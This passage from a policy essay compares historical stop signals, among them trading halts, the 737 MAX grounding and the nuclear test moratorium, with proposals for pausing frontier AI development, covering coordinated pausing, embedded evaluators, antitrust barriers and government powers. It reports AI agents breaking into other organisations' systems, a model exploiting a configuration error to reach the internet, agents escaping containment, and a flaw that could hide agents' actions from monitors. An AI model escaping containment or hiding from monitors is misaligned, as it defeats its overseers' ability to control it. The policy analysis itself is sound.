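If the index closed at 5,000, the next day's three thresholds would be 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The first two apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can stop trading only once a day.

The first halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On 9 March the index fell 7 percent within five minutes of the opening, and trading stopped and restarted on schedule. Investors had to comply because the exchanges' computers stopped matching their orders. The halts gave people time to think but did not remove the reasons for selling, and on 16 March the index still closed 12 percent down.

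A threshold that everyone can see coming may also cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. China introduced a similar system in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5 percent and a closure for the day at 7 percent. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator then suspended the system, saying that investors had rushed to sell as prices neared the limit. The American test rush of 1958 was similar but took place over a longer period. A capability threshold for AI could cause a similar rush, with developers hurrying to finish and deploy models just below it.

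Trading halts work smoothly because of three conditions that AI lacks. First, everyone accepts the index as the right measure, and it updates every second, while AI researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous capability. Second, a 15-minute wait does almost no harm. Third, the exchanges own the machines on which trading happens, while an equivalent for AI would need control of the chips that every frontier developer uses.

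### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Each national regulator decides what may fly in its own airspace, and no international body can ground an aircraft type. Regulators usually follow the one that certified the aircraft, which for the 737 MAX was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

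In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, other regulators grounded the aircraft before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did. China did so on 11 March, pointing out that both crashes involved new planes and happened shortly after take-off. Indonesia followed the same day, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA grounded it a few hours later, partly on the same evidence.

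The regulators that first grounded the Boeing 737 MAX had no better data than the FAA. They considered two similar crashes enough reason to ground the aircraft until someone showed it was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause before it would act. The FAA's own analysts had already estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

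Airlines obeyed because flying a grounded aircraft is illegal and anyone can see it in the sky. The stop cost Boeing about $20 billion, and nobody knew when it would end. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. The European regulator did its own review and lifted its order in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not return the aircraft to commercial service until January 2023.

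Separate national decisions therefore grounded the 737 MAX almost worldwide in three days, without any agreement on who should call a stop. Regulators could do something similar to an AI model already on sale, as the US government did to Fable 5. But the grounding affected one company's product, and Boeing's rival Airbus could keep building and selling planes. The regulators were also controlling use in their own territory. China could keep the 737 MAX out of its airspace, but no regulator can keep a developer from training a model abroad. People can also learn from a plane crash and fix the cause, which may not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

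### The five cases compared

| Case | Who decides | Evidence | How fast | Who obeyed, and why | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Eleven scientists, backed by the National Academy of Sciences | Expert judgment of possible harm | 13 months from first alarm to letter | Apparently all scientists in the field; peer pressure, dependence on public funding | Conference after seven months, then NIH guidelines |
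| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Each of three governments | Scientists' view that a ban was verifiable | Seven months from the first Soviet suspension to the joint halt | All three, for almost 34 months; each expected the others to respond in kind | Soviet Union resumed, then the United States |
| WHO emergency | Director-General, advised by a committee | Case reports, mostly from affected states | 138 days for Ebola; eight days from the first meeting in 2020 | Governments, selectively; no penalties | Director-General ends it after reviews |
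| US trading halts | Nobody at the time; the exchanges set the rule in advance | Fall in the S&P 500 | At once | All investors on the exchanges; computers stop matching orders | Automatically, after 15 minutes or at the next day's opening |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Each national regulator | Two similar crashes, then satellite data | One to three days after the second crash | All airlines; legal orders | Each regulator lifted its own order, the FAA after 20 months |

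The two slowest official responses came from agencies that depended on the parties their decisions would affect. WHO hesitated over Ebola partly because it feared offending the governments it relied on. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing for technical knowledge, and even delegated some of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's employees. It took 135 days after the first crash to ground the aircraft, almost exactly as long as WHO took to respond to Ebola. Both agencies already had signs of danger during these delays. An AI agency that depended on developers for evidence, staff or access could easily be slow in the same way.

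Automatic rules avoid this, but only because someone has already found a reliable number to base them on. Without one, the best available protection may be to have several adjudicators who can act separately. China's decision to ground the 737 MAX, for example, put pressure on regulators that might otherwise have waited for the FAA.

### Why people obeyed some signals and not others

The number of parties matters only if each can refuse. A trading halt stops millions of investors at once without needing their consent. The test moratorium had the fewest parties, but any one of its three governments could end it, and it broke down. A single French test showed that governments outside the moratorium could weaken it too. Having few parties, a popular explanation for why stops work, therefore explains these cases poorly.

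Visible compliance doesn't explain the difference either. The Soviet Union announced its return to testing, and governments that went against WHO's travel advice did so openly. The biologists' pause held even though their compliance was much harder to check. Visibility removes the fear that a rival is cheating in secret, and the testing moratorium might never have started without it, but it doesn't stop a party that is willing to resume openly.

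Compliance with a stop signal seems to depend less on legal force than on whether the people behind the signal control something the parties need. The two stops with real legal power, the trading halts and the groundings, achieved complete compliance. But the biologists obeyed without a law, and governments disregarded advice issued under the International Health Regulations, which are law. Exchanges control the trading system, aviation regulators control airspace, and NIH controlled research grants even before it wrote any rules. WHO controls nothing comparable, and neither superpower controlled anything the other needed in order to test.

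A stop is also easier to accept when waiting does little harm. A 15-minute halt is trivial, and the biologists gave up a few types of experiment for some months while continuing with most of their work. The grounding of the 737 MAX shows that people will obey even a very expensive stop if they have no choice. For the nuclear powers, waiting became harder over time, as each side's weapons designers and generals worried about what the other might be preparing.

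A known end matters least of the five. Investors know to the minute when trading will resume, and the biologists knew a conference would review their pause early the next year. But the airlines had no date, and WHO's three-month limit did not persuade governments to follow its recommendations. An end date probably matters most for voluntary stops. The test moratorium had one for its first 14 months, then continued for another 20 months with little more to sustain it than the expectation that whoever resumed first would prompt the others to resume.

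The signals that people obeyed until the official end either required them to give up little or came from someone who controlled something they needed. The test moratorium and WHO's declarations met neither condition. Five famous cases can't prove a rule, and both conditions partly applied to the biologists, so nobody can say which mattered more to them. The pattern is still discouraging for a long voluntary pause in AI, which would require developers to give up a lot and which nobody could enforce.

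A short pause looks more plausible. The moratorium held for more than five times as long as the six-month pause that the 2023 petition requested, although it is usually remembered as a failure and the governments involved were preparing for nuclear war with each other.

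## Signals that developers could give one another

Developers could call a short pause without waiting for a government. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way to do this that ties the pause to test results instead of a date. Felstead calls it the most developed pause proposal.

### Test, pause, notify, investigate, resume

Every frontier model would be tested for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, stop work on similar models, restrict access to any already on sale, and hold back related research so that others couldn't quickly build the same thing. Participants would have to keep their frontier models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, because nobody can recall a model that other people have downloaded.

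The first developer then gives the stop signal by notifying the other developers of the failure, which it could do directly, through a public announcement, or through a third party. The others then pause work on models like the one that failed.

During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft and works out why it failed. The developer then tries to make the model safer and adds controls on its use. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this threshold be stricter than the one that triggered the pause and involve more varied tests.

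They leave open what counts as failing and what makes two models "similar". Similarity may be harder to define, because OpenAI would have to judge whether its own model resembles an Anthropic model whose internals it has never seen. The definition would also determine how many developers stop after each failure, from almost none if it is narrow to the whole industry if it is broad.

A broad definition would also multiply false alarms. Suppose five developers each test four safe models a year, and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of them. A developer that responds only to its own results stops by mistake about once every five years. If every failure stops all five, each stops by mistake about once a year.

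### Who would call the pause

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce and end a pause:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces a pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers only | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
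| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Under voluntary pausing, developers would publish their test results before releasing a model, and outside researchers could raise concerns. A public outcry might then push the developer and its rivals to stop. This version needs no contract or law, but a developer can ignore the pressure or choose tests that its model will pass. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other three versions.

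A pausing agreement is a contract between developers, with an independent arbitrator for disputes. Courts rarely force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could keep developing and pay the penalty. Alternatively, each developer could sign up separately with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum could make pausing a condition of membership.

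With a shared auditor, every developer hires the same organisation to test its models. If a model fails, the auditor tells all the developers to stop, and none resumes without its permission. The auditor would both judge whether developers should stop and send the signal they all watch for, which no developer can do for its rivals. Alaga and Schuett consider this the most promising version, though they doubt that companies would readily give one organisation so much power over their revenue.

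They think the law should eventually require developers to test and pause. A regulator could demand information and impose fines, and elected governments would have a say. But laws take time, companies may lobby to weaken them, and a business-friendly government may not want to enforce them.

### Objections to the scheme

Alaga and Schuett raise many of the objections themselves. A developer might trigger a pause dishonestly, either to hold its rivals back if it is ahead or to catch up if it is behind. They hope that transparent tests and whistleblowers would deter this. Developers could also improve their methods on small models during a pause and then combine the improvements in a sudden jump afterwards, as the Soviet Union prepared new nuclear tests during its moratorium.

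In 2023 they thought the risk of China catching up was overblown, because pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. The last reason is much less convincing now. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei now says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

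Amodei objects to the early pause proposals for a different reason. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so developers would have had little use for the extra time. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now. His objection applies better to the 2023 petition than to this scheme, which stops work only when there is a dangerous model to study.

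### What developers have adopted

Developers have adopted the parts of the scheme they can carry out alone. thezvi says the major labs all test their models before release and that outside testing is now standard too, although he doubts that the tests have any real consequences. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some of their own work.

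Developers have made less progress on notifying rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but the agreement does not require any of them to stop development.

METR is a possible shared auditor. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, Alaga and Schuett thought it was the only organization that could fill the role. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not yet have formal arrangements with developers. By October 2026, it had staff inside Anthropic and had reviewed some of OpenAI's internal systems. But no developer has promised to stop if METR finds a danger at a rival.

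### Two promises that pull in opposite directions

Anthropic's conditional commitment of June 2026 comes closest to such a promise. Anthropic described a meaningful pause as one in which several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, stop under the same conditions and can each verify that the others have stopped. It argued that pausing alone would only change who was ahead, and it had already dropped a promise to pause on its own.

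OpenAI has made a conditional promise in the opposite direction. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

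Under their promises, Anthropic would pause only if every rival that matters also stopped, while a careless release by a single rival would be enough for OpenAI to loosen its safeguards. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to show restraint. There is a 66 percent chance that all four do so and a 34 percent chance that at least one doesn't. The least careful company can therefore both prevent Anthropic's pause and lead OpenAI to loosen its safeguards.

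OpenAI's clause is reasonable enough for a company acting alone. If customers can already buy a dangerous system elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm and lose it more business. But if OpenAI publicly admitted that it was relaxing its safeguards, the admission would work rather like a go signal, because the remaining developers would learn that they now stood to lose more business by being cautious.

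If AI developers are in an assurance game, even a loose promise from one can make the others more confident. In that case, the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is too harsh in dismissing Anthropic's June promise as one the company will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work more than once in 2026:

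| When | Who | What stopped | How long | What ended it | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Release of its model Mythos | About four months | Anthropic released it | Probably closed part of Anthropic's lead, by Amodei's account |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks for the former; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's own decision | Anthropic paused some training too |
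| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision | OpenAI paused some training too |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after OpenAI tested its containment | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| November–January or later | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Still in force in early December | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November; OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the 19th |

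The August pauses followed the discovery that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic described its own measures in a post on 31 August.

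OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI cut its research environments off from the internet and set teams of agents to break out of them. The agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

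This was a real test, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the work in some detail. But OpenAI designed the test, judged the result and decided when to restart. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

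Anthropic's winter delay is narrower than the headlines suggested, since the company still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It has since put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Those transfers are better evidence of a sacrifice than the postponed start date, because what Anthropic gives up by making them doesn't depend on a schedule that only Anthropic knows.

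### Did any of these pauses work as a signal?

None of these pauses came with a request that others stop, and there is no good evidence that one company paused because another had. The closest case is August, when the two companies held back similar work, but each had just found break-ins by its own agents, which explains the timing without any signal between them.

The September pause shows how late such news can arrive. OpenAI stopped on 20 September but did not disclose it until about the 25th, so Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 on the 22nd is little evidence of how it would have responded to a public stop signal. OpenAI restarted on 1 October and announced it on the 23rd. A rival that had paused in response and waited for OpenAI to announce its restart would have stayed idle for 22 days after OpenAI resumed, twice as long as OpenAI's own pause.

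Anthropic's delay also became public indirectly. Tech Trenches points out that the company's stock market prospectus of 26 October listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Amodei's essay drew attention to it five weeks later. Outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see when pretraining begins. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement there carries legal risk, but investors can't use it to check when the delay ends.

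Google gave no sign of following. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Developers did match each other on a less demanding commitment. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. A public commitment can evidently prompt a rival to match it when it demands little and is specific.

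### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposes to address the verification problem with embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with a desk, a company laptop and access to internal systems, who can see things that no instrument could detect from outside. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. He models the role on bank supervisors who work inside large banks.

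Six METR employees now have this kind of access at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted information.

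Other evaluators get less access. Those on the middle of Anthropic's three tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those on the lowest tier see less, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic keeps model designs from METR partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. To limit leaks, METR bars staff outside the evaluation team from seeing what the team learns, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money.

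The arrangement has weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and both initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to Tech Trenches, most of the evidence METR found most informative was redacted from its first report on Anthropic, in November. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, while large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

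Krell's objection matters less for a pause than for a full audit. Evaluators must understand thousands of decisions to judge whether a company is safe, but they mainly need to know what its chips are doing to judge whether it has paused. A frontier pretraining run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, so a few people with access to the job schedules and electricity bills could probably notice one, provided they knew about every data centre the company rents. Smaller experiments would be much harder to tell apart from permitted safety research.

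Redactions could be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and these are what a rival would most want to know during a pause. METR could avoid the problem by publishing only whether the company has started a training run above the agreed size. If METR had staff inside every developer, it could tell each one whether any of the others had started such a run. No such arrangement exists yet. METR's published findings on Anthropic come from a stay that ended on 29 October, so they cannot show whether the company kept to its winter delay.

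### Pledges by researchers

Individual researchers, rather than their employers, could make conditional pledges. Each would promise to stop work on new capabilities if, say, 30 percent of the capability researchers at every leading company promised the same. This is an assurance contract, so nobody has to act until enough others have joined. An intermediary could keep the names secret until then, which would protect the signatories from dismissal if too few people joined.

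The appeal of a collective promise to stop work is that a company can't easily train a frontier model without its specialists. Individual resignations have much less effect. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The company released a new model later that month. *Pacing the Frontier* showed that many of his peers share the worry, but signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than promising to stop work.

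A researchers' pledge would face the same verification problem as a pause between companies, because a researcher could say she has moved to safety work and still help with capabilities. Staff who own shares would also lose money if their company stopped. Their leverage may not last, either. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. A walkout that would stop a company today might only slow it once AI systems do most of the work.

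American antitrust law exempts some collective action by workers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which discusses whether AI companies should get similar treatment, notes that this statutory exemption is much firmer protection than an agency's promise not to sue. It is uncertain whether the exemption would cover a walkout across several companies aimed at slowing a product rather than improving pay or conditions.

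### Why US law makes a credible pause risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal ("per se"), whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because competitors who all produce less can usually charge more. A coordinated pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might condemn it without considering whether the danger that prompted it was real.

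An agreement between developers might be illegal even if a court reviewed it case by case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. The Court called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

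Felstead thinks AI might be different enough for a court to be more lenient. The harm could be catastrophic, and it would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. A pause would also be easier to defend if it covered only models that had failed a test and ended when they passed, since a cartel has no reason to include such limits. But a company's lawyers have to consider that a court might take years to decide the point, and that the company could owe damages of three times the loss.

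The same features that make a pause credible would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A binding commitment establishes that the companies agreed. The duty to notify rivals creates a record of communication between competitors. Verification shows that the companies monitored each other, and penalties show that none of them was free to compete. A vague, unenforceable understanding would be safer in court, but a developer would have little reason to rely on it.

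The legal risk therefore varies between Alaga and Schuett's versions of pausing. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because each company decides alone, while a formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. Felstead considers a shared auditor easier to defend, but notes that one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

Even a conditional promise may carry some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to offer its only rival an end to a price war. The FTC treated the offer as an invitation to collude, although the rival never accepted. Anthropic's June statement has a similar structure because it makes one side's stop conditional on the other's. The similarity may end there, since Anthropic was discussing safety and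 did not mention prices.

AI developers were sued over alleged coordination before any pause had begun. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the suit on 21 September, nine days after several chief executives endorsed a slower pace. The suit claimed that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

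European law creates a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including competition over technical development. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, cites the 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that agreeing to slow innovation can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price, although the carmakers were holding back a safety improvement rather than a danger, as AI developers would be.

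### Ways around the problem

Developers could try to coordinate without making an agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company commit to pause independently, without discussing it with the others, and let an auditor or regulator pass on news of failed tests. For example, five companies could each publish a promise to stop when METR reports a certain result, and the report would then lead them all to stop without an agreement between them. No penalties would enforce these promises, so they would work only if the companies were already in something like an assurance game.

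Official guidance could make companies more confident. Under the Department of Justice's business review process, companies describe a planned arrangement and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of antitrust experts who were asked in November about safety agreements. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance or a prompt review letter. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

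An older model for such guidance dates from 2014, when the FTC and the Department of Justice said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's article calls this a useful template but says it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Guidance based on this template might help a developer warn its rivals about a dangerous behaviour, but not agree with them to stop development.

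Federal guidance also does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, which matters after the September lawsuit. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers a little more protection by guaranteeing case-by-case review for qualifying joint research ventures and ruling out triple damages for those that notify the government. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing safe harbours like this one give only partial protection.

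In September, Amodei asked for something stronger, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. He may be right, but that doesn't settle whether the companies could agree to stop without one.

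The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks the regulation would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more receptive. He thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern.

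That offer is not guidance on how competitors may collaborate. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into the question, and by October the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still discussing guidance as something the agencies might issue. If a company asked for a review letter now, the department would at least have to take a position on a specific pause.

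Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, and a rival that wanted to keep racing could not opt out. In June, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

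## Signals from a national government

A government can order every developer in its territory to stop on the same day and can punish any that carries on. Its orders can therefore work even when developers face a prisoner's dilemma, and they avoid the antitrust problem.

But no government can give orders to foreign rivals. Amodei says the American lead is usually no more than six to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a three-month American stop would use up a quarter to a half of that lead.

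The United States can slow those rivals indirectly. Amodei wants it to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote access to chips have already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia. Such measures could mean that American developers lose less ground to those rivals if they stop, but they can't make Chinese developers stop too.

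### Who could order what

| Power | Who decides | Test | What it reaches | How a stop ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Supply of one company's model in the EU | No set procedure |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | US secretary of homeland security | A serious incident has occurred | Mainly one company's running system | No set procedure |
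| White House accord (voluntary) | Each company | Whether its models work as intended | Whatever the company chooses | The company decides |
| Amodei's outline (proposal) | A qualified agency | Unacceptable risk, or capability that has outrun safety | Training, internal use and release | Not specified for blocked models |
| Court order | A judge | Whether the company is breaking the law | Whatever the order covers, at the companies sued | The judge lifts it or a higher court overturns it |

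Most of these powers apply to one company at a time. A coordinated pause needs a power that applies to several developers at once, which only Amodei's outline and the courts offer.

### The European Commission

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk in the EU.

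Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce the risk from a model, as well as to restrict the model or take it off the market. Oddly, the milder measure has the stricter test. The Commission can demand steps to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can have a model taken off the market whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

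The Act doesn't specify how a withdrawn model can return. But it lets the Commission make a developer's promises binding and close the case, and those promises could serve as conditions for lifting a withdrawal if other developers knew the terms.

This power applies late in a model's life. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. The Commission would therefore struggle to use Article 93 against a training run, or against an unreleased model that is helping to build its successor. A developer could withdraw its model from the EU and keep training the next one in California. Rivals would at least notice a withdrawal from a market of about 450 million people.

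### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could act only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. An incident would count if the system:

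- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through behaviour nobody intended;
- concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last two categories are very broad and could cover many of the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, in which agents acted out of bounds. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a minor case might lead only to the suspension of one account.

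The bill's exclusion for testing could exempt serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered it. The government could reply that the agents were no longer in a structured test when they broke into another company's computers.

A company that received an order would have to comply as soon as practicable, tell its users and submit to an audit. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not respond for five days, the request would be considered refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

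Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That is about 0.5 percent of the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic went public in November, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A company that expected to gain enormously from winning the race might be willing to pay the fine, so the government's power to also seek a court order could matter more.

The bill applies only to companies that make their technology available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that kept its best models for its own research and sold nothing would be exempt, even if its work was the most dangerous. The orders listed in the bill also concern running systems, and the bill doesn't mention training.

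Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill in 2026, his office reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Unpassed bills expire when a new Congress begins in January, so he will probably have to reintroduce it.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and the technology executives signed in September includes no power to stop AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) committed to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. These include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

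Trump called the standards "morally binding". His administration has not explained how it will monitor them, and none of the reported commitments requires a company to stop if an audit goes badly. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could use those meetings to discuss common triggers, although an agreement to stop would still carry antitrust risk.

A few days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. But Trump also tasked it with keeping America ahead in the technology, which gives it an obvious reason to prefer go signals.

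### Amodei's outline and the agency he names

In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. In November he extended the proposal to training and internal use, which a ban on releases would not affect.

His outline gives two grounds for blocking a model. One is an unacceptable risk to the public, and a block on this ground would usually affect one company at a time. The other is a capability above a fixed threshold without matching improvements in safety. If the agency published that threshold and applied it to everyone, the threshold could work as a common stop signal, because a developer that reached it would know its rivals faced the same limit.

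Amodei wants these decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He hasn't described the process or explained how a developer would get a blocked model cleared.

The agency he suggests is CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements and writes guidance. It could not order a stop today because, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has any legal duty to listen to it.

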